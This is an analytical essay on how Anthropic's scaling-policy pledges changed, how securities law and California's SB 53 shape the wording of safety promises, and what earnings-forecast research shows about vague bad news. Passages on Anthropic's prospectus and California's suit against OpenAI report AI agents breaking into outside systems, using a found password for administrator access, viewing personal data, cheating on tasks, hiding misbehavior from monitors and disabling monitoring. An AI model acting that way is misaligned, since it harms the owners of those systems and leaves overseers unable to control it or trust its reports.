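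This company was never going to stop, so anyone who trusted its precise pledge was mistaken. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were 80, the company would stop, and the pledge would be worth 10 − 60q to it. That is more than the vague pledge is worth only when q is below about 7 percent. A company would therefore choose a binding pledge mainly when it thinks it is unlikely to have to keep it.

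The company's choice depends most on what its rivals would do. If they would probably stop too, stopping might cost the company only 20. It would then honor the original precise pledge, because breaking it carries a penalty of 30, and would prefer that pledge to the vague one until q reached about 27 percent.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company defined the safeguards for its first few capability levels in detail. It deliberately left the later ones largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away, so it had promised to stop until it met standards that it had mostly not yet written.

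In its February 2026 explanation of the new policy, Anthropic said it had expected the pledge to push its own staff to build safeguards and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. When a model reached a threshold, the company would use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company alone, but hoped governments would be helping by then.

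The first two hopes partly came true. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

The thresholds didn't persuade governments, partly because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

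The later safeguards also looked harder to meet than before. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". If a future threshold had required that kind of security, keeping the pledge could have meant stopping without knowing when the company could start again. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

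### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The company also promises that if AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically, it will complete ambitious security projects, log and analyze all its critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically and publish the findings.

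The industry-wide list is more demanding. At that threshold, every developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if foreign governments or the developer's own employees try to misuse them. Making that argument would probably require security that could stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the list if other developers don't.

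The company's reason for changing the promise was a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but any developer that is careful alone loses out. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation hadn't yet arisen, so it was changing the promise before having to keep or break it.

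The old policy started with strong future safeguards, but its escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower them if rivals didn't match them. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if its rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

The table shows how this works in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. "Highly capable" models are roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research or similarly important work.

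| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
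| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has weaker safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic's own table leaves out the case in the last row. Mowshowitz noticed the omission in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed critique of version 3.0, and thinks this case is the most likely one. Anthropic later clarified, in April, that it was free to pause whenever it thought best, and its July text uses the phrase "strongly consider" for cases outside its table. An outsider could hardly ever show that a company had failed to strongly consider something.

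### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They accept that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and an actual pause could have pushed others to act. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and then carries on won't have the same effect.

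But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They saw three choices: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the last. Relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. This concern is part of a broader argument that strict thresholds distort reporting.

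They still wanted Anthropic to make firmer promises on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability level. They also thought that a company which blames collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since partly met this last complaint. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of AI development.

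Mowshowitz's criticism is the strongest because it would apply even if Anthropic had never promised anything else. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. For an outsider, the point of the old levels was to make the company do something expensive later or admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the company has to make a strong argument but also decides whether the argument is strong, so if it badly wants to release a model, it can always convince itself. He also complains that nothing in the policy stops a release in advance, and that the safeguards for automated AI research don't address the main danger, that capabilities might suddenly grow too fast for anyone to handle.

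He overstates the point about releases a little. An executive must approve relevant decisions, and the board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with its rivals. But they all use their own judgment, and no test result forces them to refuse.

The research on saving suggests that a firm minimum with freedom above it can be the best rule, and version 3.0 is structured roughly that way. Its weakness is that the minimum is low. Anthropic mostly promised to maintain protections it already had, which would stop it from weakening them if competition intensified but wouldn't have forced it to give up anything new in February. The promises about automated research go further, but they don't require the company to wait until the work is done.

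### Why the change came in February 2026

The timing fits the illustration, in which a company softens its pledge as the trigger approaches. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and the requirement, and kept only a much higher threshold for AI research.

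Something similar had happened on a smaller scale the year before. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its next security standard had to stop, and activated that standard the same month. It explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

However, a company that was honestly learning from experience would show the same pattern. If it writes thresholds years in advance, it learns most about them when its models get close, so it would discover then that the tests are ambiguous or the safeguards impractical. Rewriting the whole policy presumably also takes longer than two weeks, so the February 10 note can't have prompted it.

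Ambiguous tests are a good reason to rewrite the trigger for stopping, but Anthropic could have done that and still promised to stop. Impractical safeguards and rivals who won't stop are reasons to drop the promise itself. Anthropic did drop it, so what it expected to lose by stopping probably mattered more than the ambiguity of the tests. Semafor quotes a company executive who more or less said so, and who didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

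Money could also explain the timing. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and a promise that might halt its main business would have been awkward to explain to investors. But there is no direct evidence that plans for the share sale influenced the February rewrite. Mowshowitz also wonders whether Anthropic, to avoid violating state laws such as SB 53, now writes "goals" instead of commitments. The company had published its separate compliance framework two months before the rewrite.

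### Crossing the threshold

In July 2026 Anthropic defined the remaining threshold for AI research as a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to automated research. It said it wouldn't count a case in which AI merely kept progress from slowing down. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

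Anthropic could probably have put off this announcement, since it hadn't seen the doubling in its current models. That counts in the company's favor, although announcing the crossing would have had much more serious consequences for it under the old policy. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay. It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every rival that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. A clear lead seems unlikely, since Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

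On November 30, Amodei revealed that the company had nonetheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

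This is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise. It's harder to know how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have considered it a serious loss, though rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking may also have affected the price. OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August and September, which made a short delay less risky. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training. Outsiders can't rule that out, though another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

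Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lotz) because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the front also encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence.

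Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would unilaterally try a 14-day wait.

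## How legal exposure shapes wording

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company gained a large group of investors who could sue it for misleading them. American securities law gives the lawyers who review a listed company's statements a strong reason to keep descriptions of its current conduct vague, and a weaker reason to do the same for its plans. But the law can also punish a company for being vague about harm that has already happened.

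### Claims too general to sue over

Investors who sue over a statement must usually show that it was false or misleading and that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. Courts call a claim puffery if it is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit by investors in Cigna, a health insurer. The company had told investors it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with regulations, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of integrity. In January 2016 the government barred Cigna from enrolling new members in its private Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures, and the share price fell. The court called the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery and found the other statements too generic for investors to rely on.

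Five years earlier, the same court had let investors sue the Chinese solar manufacturer JinkoSolar. Its prospectus, which described the company to potential shareholders, had mentioned pollution-control equipment and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The investors alleged that JinkoSolar did not disclose that these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution. An AI developer therefore faces less legal risk if it writes "we take safety seriously" than if it writes "a team monitors our models around the clock", although outsiders learn much more from the second statement.

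Puffery is an unreliable defense, as Goldman Sachs found. The bank had told shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for handling conflicts of interest. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of selling clients an investment without revealing that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped design it. Shareholders sued, and the trial judge refused to treat the bank's statements as puffery.

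In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in the case that courts should consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the share price. In 2023, after 13 years of litigation, an appeals court ruled that the shareholders couldn't sue as a group because Goldman's general statements were too far removed from the specific revelations that preceded the fall in price.

### Warnings attached to forecasts

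Specific warnings can protect a company from liability for its forecasts. In 1993 an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned that it hadn't opened yet and had no record of earnings. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can keep a forecast from being legally misleading because a reasonable investor reads the two together. The court added that a blanket warning about risk wouldn't be enough.

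The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. It protects a company in private lawsuits if the company labeled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make events turn out differently. Even without such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Most appeals courts that have considered the question treat these as two separate protections, so good warnings can protect even a forecast that the company didn't believe.

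The safe harbor covers management's plans as well as its financial forecasts, so it would probably cover a promise to halt training. It doesn't cover statements about the present or the past.

Congress also excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. IPO buyers have no history of public reports against which to judge the company's forecasts. The company can still rely on the older doctrine. But under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses caused by a material error in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

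### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. In 1996, a federal judge in New York compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch when the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. An appeals court in California ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue over the warning. The Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling stood. Another appeals court had taken a narrower view of liability in 2015, reasoning that investors don't read warnings about the future as descriptions of the present. A careful lawyer would probably word warnings to satisfy the California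 court, which is the stricter of the two.

The table applies these rules to hypothetical statements by a publicly traded AI developer. The results are rough guesses, since a court would look at the circumstances of each case.

| Statement | Probable treatment in an investor's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| "Safety comes first." | Puffery |
| "We plan to halt training of any model that scores above 60 percent," with specific warnings about what could change the plan | Protected by the safe harbor, or possibly by the older doctrine in an IPO |
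| "We tested every model before release," when one model went untested | Unprotected, if the missing test was material |
| "Attackers could get past our safeguards," when some already have | Possibly misleading |

The exact plan in the second row is almost as safe from investors' lawsuits as the slogan in the first, so fear of those lawsuits is a poor explanation for leaving the number out of a promise. It better explains why companies say little about what they currently do. But an exact promise does lead to awkward questions. Once a developer has named a score of 60 percent, people will ask whether its latest model exceeded that, and the answer will be a statement of fact.

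### How companies respond

The best evidence on how companies react to these rules comes from their financial disclosures. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examines 523 computer and drug companies before and after the 1995 act. More of them issued earnings or sales forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts rose.

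Both increases were statistically significant. Technology companies were booming in those years, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. But disclosure increased most among companies at high risk of being sued, which the boom alone doesn't easily explain. The safe harbor seems to have encouraged companies to say more about the future, as Congress intended.

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) followed the companies involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. These companies told investors less after the lawsuits than before, even though the safe harbor for forward-looking statements was already in force. Their managers may have concluded that the safe harbor didn't protect them well enough, or they may have had more bad news to hide.

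Until the SEC made risk factor lists compulsory in annual reports in 2005, companies could choose whether to include them, with the safe harbor as an incentive. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) found that while the lists were voluntary, companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The difference shrank after 2005 as the other companies improved. Fear of lawsuits can therefore make warnings clearer as well as produce boilerplate, at least when a court will ask whether the warnings were meaningful.

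In *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011) used word lists to measure how optimistic companies sounded in their earnings announcements. Companies that investors later sued had sounded more optimistic than others in similar financial circumstances, and the lawsuits targeted their more optimistic statements. The risk of a lawsuit was greater still if executives had also been selling unusual amounts of stock.

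The study doesn't prove that cheerful wording causes lawsuits, because a company hiding trouble may both sound cheerful and deserve to be sued. Still, a lawyer who read it would probably advise a client to sound gloomier. The client could do that without being vague, since "we expect to lose $2 billion" is both gloomy and exact.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. It couldn't use the safe harbor for this document because the sale was an IPO. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. That is roughly the most that buyers could recover under the Securities Act of 1933 if a material error made the shares worthless.

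The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They made up about 30 percent of the filing.

Much of the wording in Anthropic's IPO filing avoids Facebook's mistake by acknowledging what has already happened. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians.

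Anthropic was also specific about some incidents. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

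Anthropic was less direct about the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability between 10 and 25 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

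The corresponding sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised", attributes the concerns to people inside and outside the company, and says that AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It does not say whether Anthropic as a company agrees with them or how likely the company thinks the danger is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

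The law probably explains part of this. Investors can sue over an important risk that a company left out, so Anthropic had to mention extinction. But anyone harmed by one of its models could quote a blunt warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic even tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Reporting other people's concerns lets the company inform investors without adding much to the evidence against itself.

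Amodei's estimate was already public, so leaving it out gave Anthropic little protection. The company may have wanted to avoid frightening buyers. It may also have no agreed figure, since Amodei's colleagues could reasonably disagree with his estimate.

Anthropic admits that its models may improve "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also disclosed a delay in training, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was apparently the delay Amodei described on November 30. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

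Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own. In his reading, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants other measures to apply to the whole industry. The company also says that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. This is consistent with its voluntary policy, which promises little if a close rival has weaker safeguards. On this point, the company seems to have told investors much the same thing as everyone else, though in a drier tone.

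Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is much more exact about who controls the company than about its purpose. The cover specifies that a special share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social aim, Anthropic must also "balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people it affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly, but the cover doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors could therefore defend either delaying or releasing a profitable model as a reasonable balance.

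Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that although the filing shows who can pause a release, investors should ask whether that authority would last if the company missed a revenue target.

The October wording may not be final. Anthropic filed its third amendment on November 17, and a court would judge the version in force at the time of the sale.

### California's rule on misleading statements

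Investor lawsuits concern people who lost money on shares. California's SB 53 covers safety statements directly, even if the developer has never sold shares to the public.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

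The second ban makes exact promises riskier. Suppose a developer's framework requires 40 evaluations a year, each by a fixed date, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of running late. The developer will miss at least one deadline in about 55 percent of years. In those years, it can't truthfully announce that it followed its framework in full. If the framework had required only "regular" evaluations, the same developer could make the announcement every year.

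Although a court might decide that a test completed three days late wasn't material, a cautious lawyer would rather avoid the argument, and the easiest way to do that is to take the dates out of the framework. This makes it plausible that Anthropic now writes "goals" because of laws like SB 53, as Mowshowitz suspects, though he has no direct evidence for it.

SB 53 makes an exception for a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who checked the records but overlooked one late evaluation would probably qualify, while one who announced full compliance without checking might be sincere but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to keep good records and protects honest judgments about borderline cases, such as whether a safeguard was "adequate".

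The exception applies only to statements. A large developer has a separate duty to follow its framework, and the late evaluation could breach that duty even if the company reported it honestly. The exception therefore reduces the risk of reporting on an exact promise, but not of breaking one.

A $1 million penalty is tiny for a company that has just sold tens of billions of dollars in shares. A court's finding that the company misled the public about safety would cost it more, because customers would hear of it and investors could cite it in their own lawsuits.

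Anthropic reduces its legal exposure somewhat by keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about a framework applies to the compliance framework, so the company can make a more ambitious promise in the voluntary policy at less legal risk. But the law's broader ban covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever they appear, so Anthropic could still be in trouble if it falsely announced that it had kept a promise in the voluntary policy. Changing the promise openly would be much safer, since a sincere plan doesn't become a false statement when the company later abandons it.

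### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive and that its conduct is a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms or endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

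OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Bonta calls the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The federal safe harbor won't help OpenAI, because it applies only to private securities lawsuits. OpenAI could still argue, much as Cigna did, that some of its assurances were too general to deceive anyone. Bonta contrasts those assurances with specific conduct, alleging that OpenAI developed models that cheat on tasks, hide their misbehavior from monitors and attack other companies' systems. A general claim is harder to dismiss as harmless if the company knew of facts that plainly contradicted it. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

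Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Boone reports that he cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may decide to publish less research of this kind. SB 53 still requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to publish everything they learn about why their safeguards fail.

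## What earnings forecasts show about avoiding exact targets

Frontier developers have made too few safety promises for anyone to measure how often self-interest makes the wording vague. Accounting researchers have a much larger record in earnings forecasts. Managers of listed companies often forecast their company's earnings and decide how exact to be, and the company reports the real figure within months.

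### Four ways to state a forecast

*The Roles that Forecast Surprise and Forecast Error Play in Determining Management Forecast Precision* (Choi, Myers and colleagues, 2010) gives examples of the forms a forecast can take. The safety promises beside them in this table are invented.

| Form | Forecast of earnings per share | Similar promise from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Point | "$1.00" | "We will delay training by eight weeks" |
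| Range | "Between $0.50 and $1.50" | "By six to ten weeks" |
| One-sided bound | "At least $0.50" | "By at least six weeks" |
| Words alone | "Better next year" | "By as long as it takes" |

Choi and colleagues collected 16,872 annual earnings forecasts made by 2,735 companies between 1995 and 2004. Of the 379 companies that made exactly two forecasts, 46 percent used a different form for the second, so managers weren't just following a fixed company practice. Single-number forecasts fell from 49 percent of the total in 1995 to 12 percent in 2004, while ranges rose from 42 to 82 percent.

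A manager might forecast a wide earnings range because next year's sales are hard to predict, or because they know the likely figure quite well and don't want investors to know it. Studies of forecast precision need to separate these explanations, but most do so only partly.

### Exact good news and vague bad news

Some evidence suggests that investors react more strongly to precise forecasts. Among 868 forecasts that American companies issued for 1983 to 1986, a surprise of a given size moved the share price more when the forecast was more precise. If investors do react this way, managers who want a high share price have a motive to state good news exactly and bad news vaguely.

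Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, studied a random sample of 93 companies listed on NASDAQ between 1981 and 1990. The companies volunteered earnings news only about once for every ten quarterly announcements. They tended to give good news as a single figure or range for the year's earnings per share, and bad news as a statement in words about the current quarter.

Bad news may simply be harder to quantify. Managers also risk a lawsuit if they withhold it, so some may warn investors before they have a figure. But the bad news in Skinner's sample mostly concerned the current quarter, which managers should usually know more about than the full year, so uncertainty alone is a somewhat weak explanation for the vagueness.

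Choi and colleagues tried to test the two explanations separately. They measured surprise by the gap between the manager's forecast and what analysts expected, and uncertainty by how wrong the forecast turned out to be. Forecasts became less precise as the surprise grew, especially when the news was bad. Among numerical forecasts, 28.7 percent of those with good news gave a single figure, compared with 18.7 percent of those with bad news.

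The separation was imperfect because big surprises also tended to be big errors, with a correlation of 0.75. The effect of uncertainty was clear in only some versions of the analysis. When the researchers sorted news by how the share price reacted instead of by what analysts had expected, the gap between good and bad news nearly disappeared. But they also cite a survey in which some chief financial officers admitted that they didn't mind "fuzziness" in bad news.

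### Lawsuits and rivals

Exact forecasts might also help competitors or give investors grounds to sue. Bamber and Cheon (1998), in *Discretionary management earnings forecast disclosures*, looked for both effects. According to Choi and colleagues, Bamber and Cheon found less precise forecasts in industries that a few companies dominate, where a rival could presumably make the most use of an exact number. They also expected vaguer forecasts from companies with concentrated ownership, which may face closer monitoring and a greater risk of lawsuits, but didn't find them. Choi and colleagues found neither effect in their larger, later sample.

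Evidence is mixed on whether the threat of lawsuits discourages managers from issuing forecasts at all. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) found that managers issued forecasts more often in Canada than in the United States, where investors sue much more readily. But CFO Dive describes research on a ruling by a federal appeals court in the western United States that made investor lawsuits harder to win. Three years later, companies under that court averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. Investors can sue over a forecast that proves wrong or over bad news disclosed too late, so the threat of lawsuits can either discourage forecasts or encourage them.

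Rajgopal (2006) examined 96 companies that publicly gave up quarterly forecasts and found that their shares lost an average of 4.8 percent over the three days around the announcement. The drop was associated with poor performance afterwards, so investors seem to have been right to treat the announcement as bad news. Investors could see that these companies had stopped forecasting, which made them easier to judge than companies that had never issued forecasts.

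### Precision just before managers trade

The most convincing evidence of self-interest comes from managers' trades in their own companies' shares. Executives want a high share price before they sell and a low one before they buy. Uncertainty might make bad news vaguer than good news, but it shouldn't reverse that pattern when an executive is about to buy.

Cheng, Luo and Yue (2013), in *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision*, used this reversal to test 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006. They measured precision by the width of the forecast range, counting a single-number forecast as zero width. They controlled for managers' uncertainty and the precision of the company's earlier forecasts. The table compares forecasts made before insiders traded with other forecasts.

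| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Before insiders sold shares | More precise | Less precise |
| Before insiders bought shares | Less precise | More precise |

All four results match what would benefit the person trading. If managers were vague about bad news only because they couldn't measure it, those about to buy shares shouldn't have been unusually exact about it.

The effect was weaker in companies with many institutional investors, who watch managers more closely, and stronger where outsiders found it hard to judge how much managers knew. It was also weaker when self-interest called for a narrower range, as it did when the news was good. Actual earnings are more likely to fall outside a narrow range, so managers apparently saw more risk in narrowing the range for good news than in widening it for bad news.

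Some doubt remains, because an executive who is sure that a bad quarter is a passing problem might both forecast it exactly and buy shares, without trying to manipulate anyone. Cheng and colleagues tested whether precision was influencing the trades, rather than the reverse, and concluded that it wasn't, but no control can fully account for private confidence. Confidence explains the sales less well, though, since executives who were confident about good news would have less reason to sell.

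*The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility* gives a more favorable account, in which executives issue more accurate and more conservative forecasts before selling shares because they fear lawsuits. The two findings are partly compatible. A manager can raise the share price by stating true good news very precisely, which is both accurate and self-serving. But being vague about bad news before a sale is harder to reconcile with conservative forecasting.

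### Where managers aim within a range

A range can mislead even if the true figure falls inside it. Readers tend to take the midpoint as the company's best guess. That was about right for forecasts from the late 1990s, but the midpoint later became a poor guide. In 24,806 range forecasts for quarters from 2002 to 2010, actual earnings exceeded the top of the range 46 percent of the time and matched it another 16 percent.

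Managers had a good reason to keep expectations low, because by then investors were rewarding companies that beat analysts' expectations and punishing those that fell short. Suppose a company forecasts between $0.90 and $1.10 a share. If it followed the average pattern for those years, it would earn about $1.12, while analysts who had read the forecast would expect about $1.01. The analysts would have corrected only 9 percent of the forecast's bias, and the company would announce that it had beaten expectations.

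Quarters with more than one forecast help to rule out the possibility that companies inflated their reported earnings to beat an honest forecast, or that their managers were gloomy by nature. On average, the last forecast was more pessimistic than the first. Both concerned the same reported figure, so inflating it wouldn't explain the change, and a person's temperament doesn't usually change in two months. Fast-growing companies, which investors punish most for disappointing results, also showed more of the bias.

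The analysts may not have been fooled. They depend on managers for information and may have gone along with a low target to stay on good terms. Tang, Zarowin and Zhang (2015), in *How do analysts interpret management range forecasts?*, found that analysts gave more weight to the bottom of a range than to the top. Share prices, however, moved as if investors treated the top of the range as the real forecast.

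### Exact numbers with little behind them

Managers can use vagueness for effect, but Hayward and Fitza (2017) argue in *Pseudo-Precision?* that they also use very exact forecasts to look in control after something has gone wrong. According to the magazine CFO, the study covered 2,918 companies over seven years, and their forecast ranges were about eight cents wide on average. Managers who had missed the previous year's forecast narrowed the range by about three cents, and those whose latest merger or acquisition had drawn a bad reaction from investors narrowed it by about four.

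Managers who had just been wrong gave more precise forecasts, though one would expect them to allow more room for error. Hayward and Fitza conclude that the extra precision generally didn't come from better knowledge. Even so, replacing an average range with a single number added about half a percent to the company's return around the announcement.

This doesn't contradict the findings on vague bad news, because the setback was already public and the managers were trying to persuade people to believe their forecast of what would come next. The narrowing was greater when they were raising an earlier forecast.

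Investors may not be easily impressed by exact forecasts. In a working paper, *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts*, Asay, Hribar and Quinto (2023) found that managers often gave single numbers both when analysts disagreed most about a company and when they disagreed least. Most of the experienced investors they surveyed thought a range was more credible and informative than a single number. The market also responded more strongly to ranges.

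That complicates earlier studies, including Cheng and colleagues', which treat a single number as the most precise forecast. Cheng and colleagues did check that investors in their sample reacted more strongly to precise forecasts, so their main result probably holds. But a manager who has no idea how wide the range should be can still give a single number.

### From earnings forecasts to safety promises

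Some of these habits could easily appear in safety promises. A developer can report a good test result to one decimal place and describe a failed safeguard only in words. It can also set a bound it expects to beat. When Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by "at least six weeks", he may have had no better estimate. But if the company privately expected ten weeks, the extra four would later look like additional caution.

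Anthropic's sixfold safety margin and OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge are examples of false precision. Neither shows that the company meant to impress anyone, but a company can put a number in a promise without having worked out what the number means.

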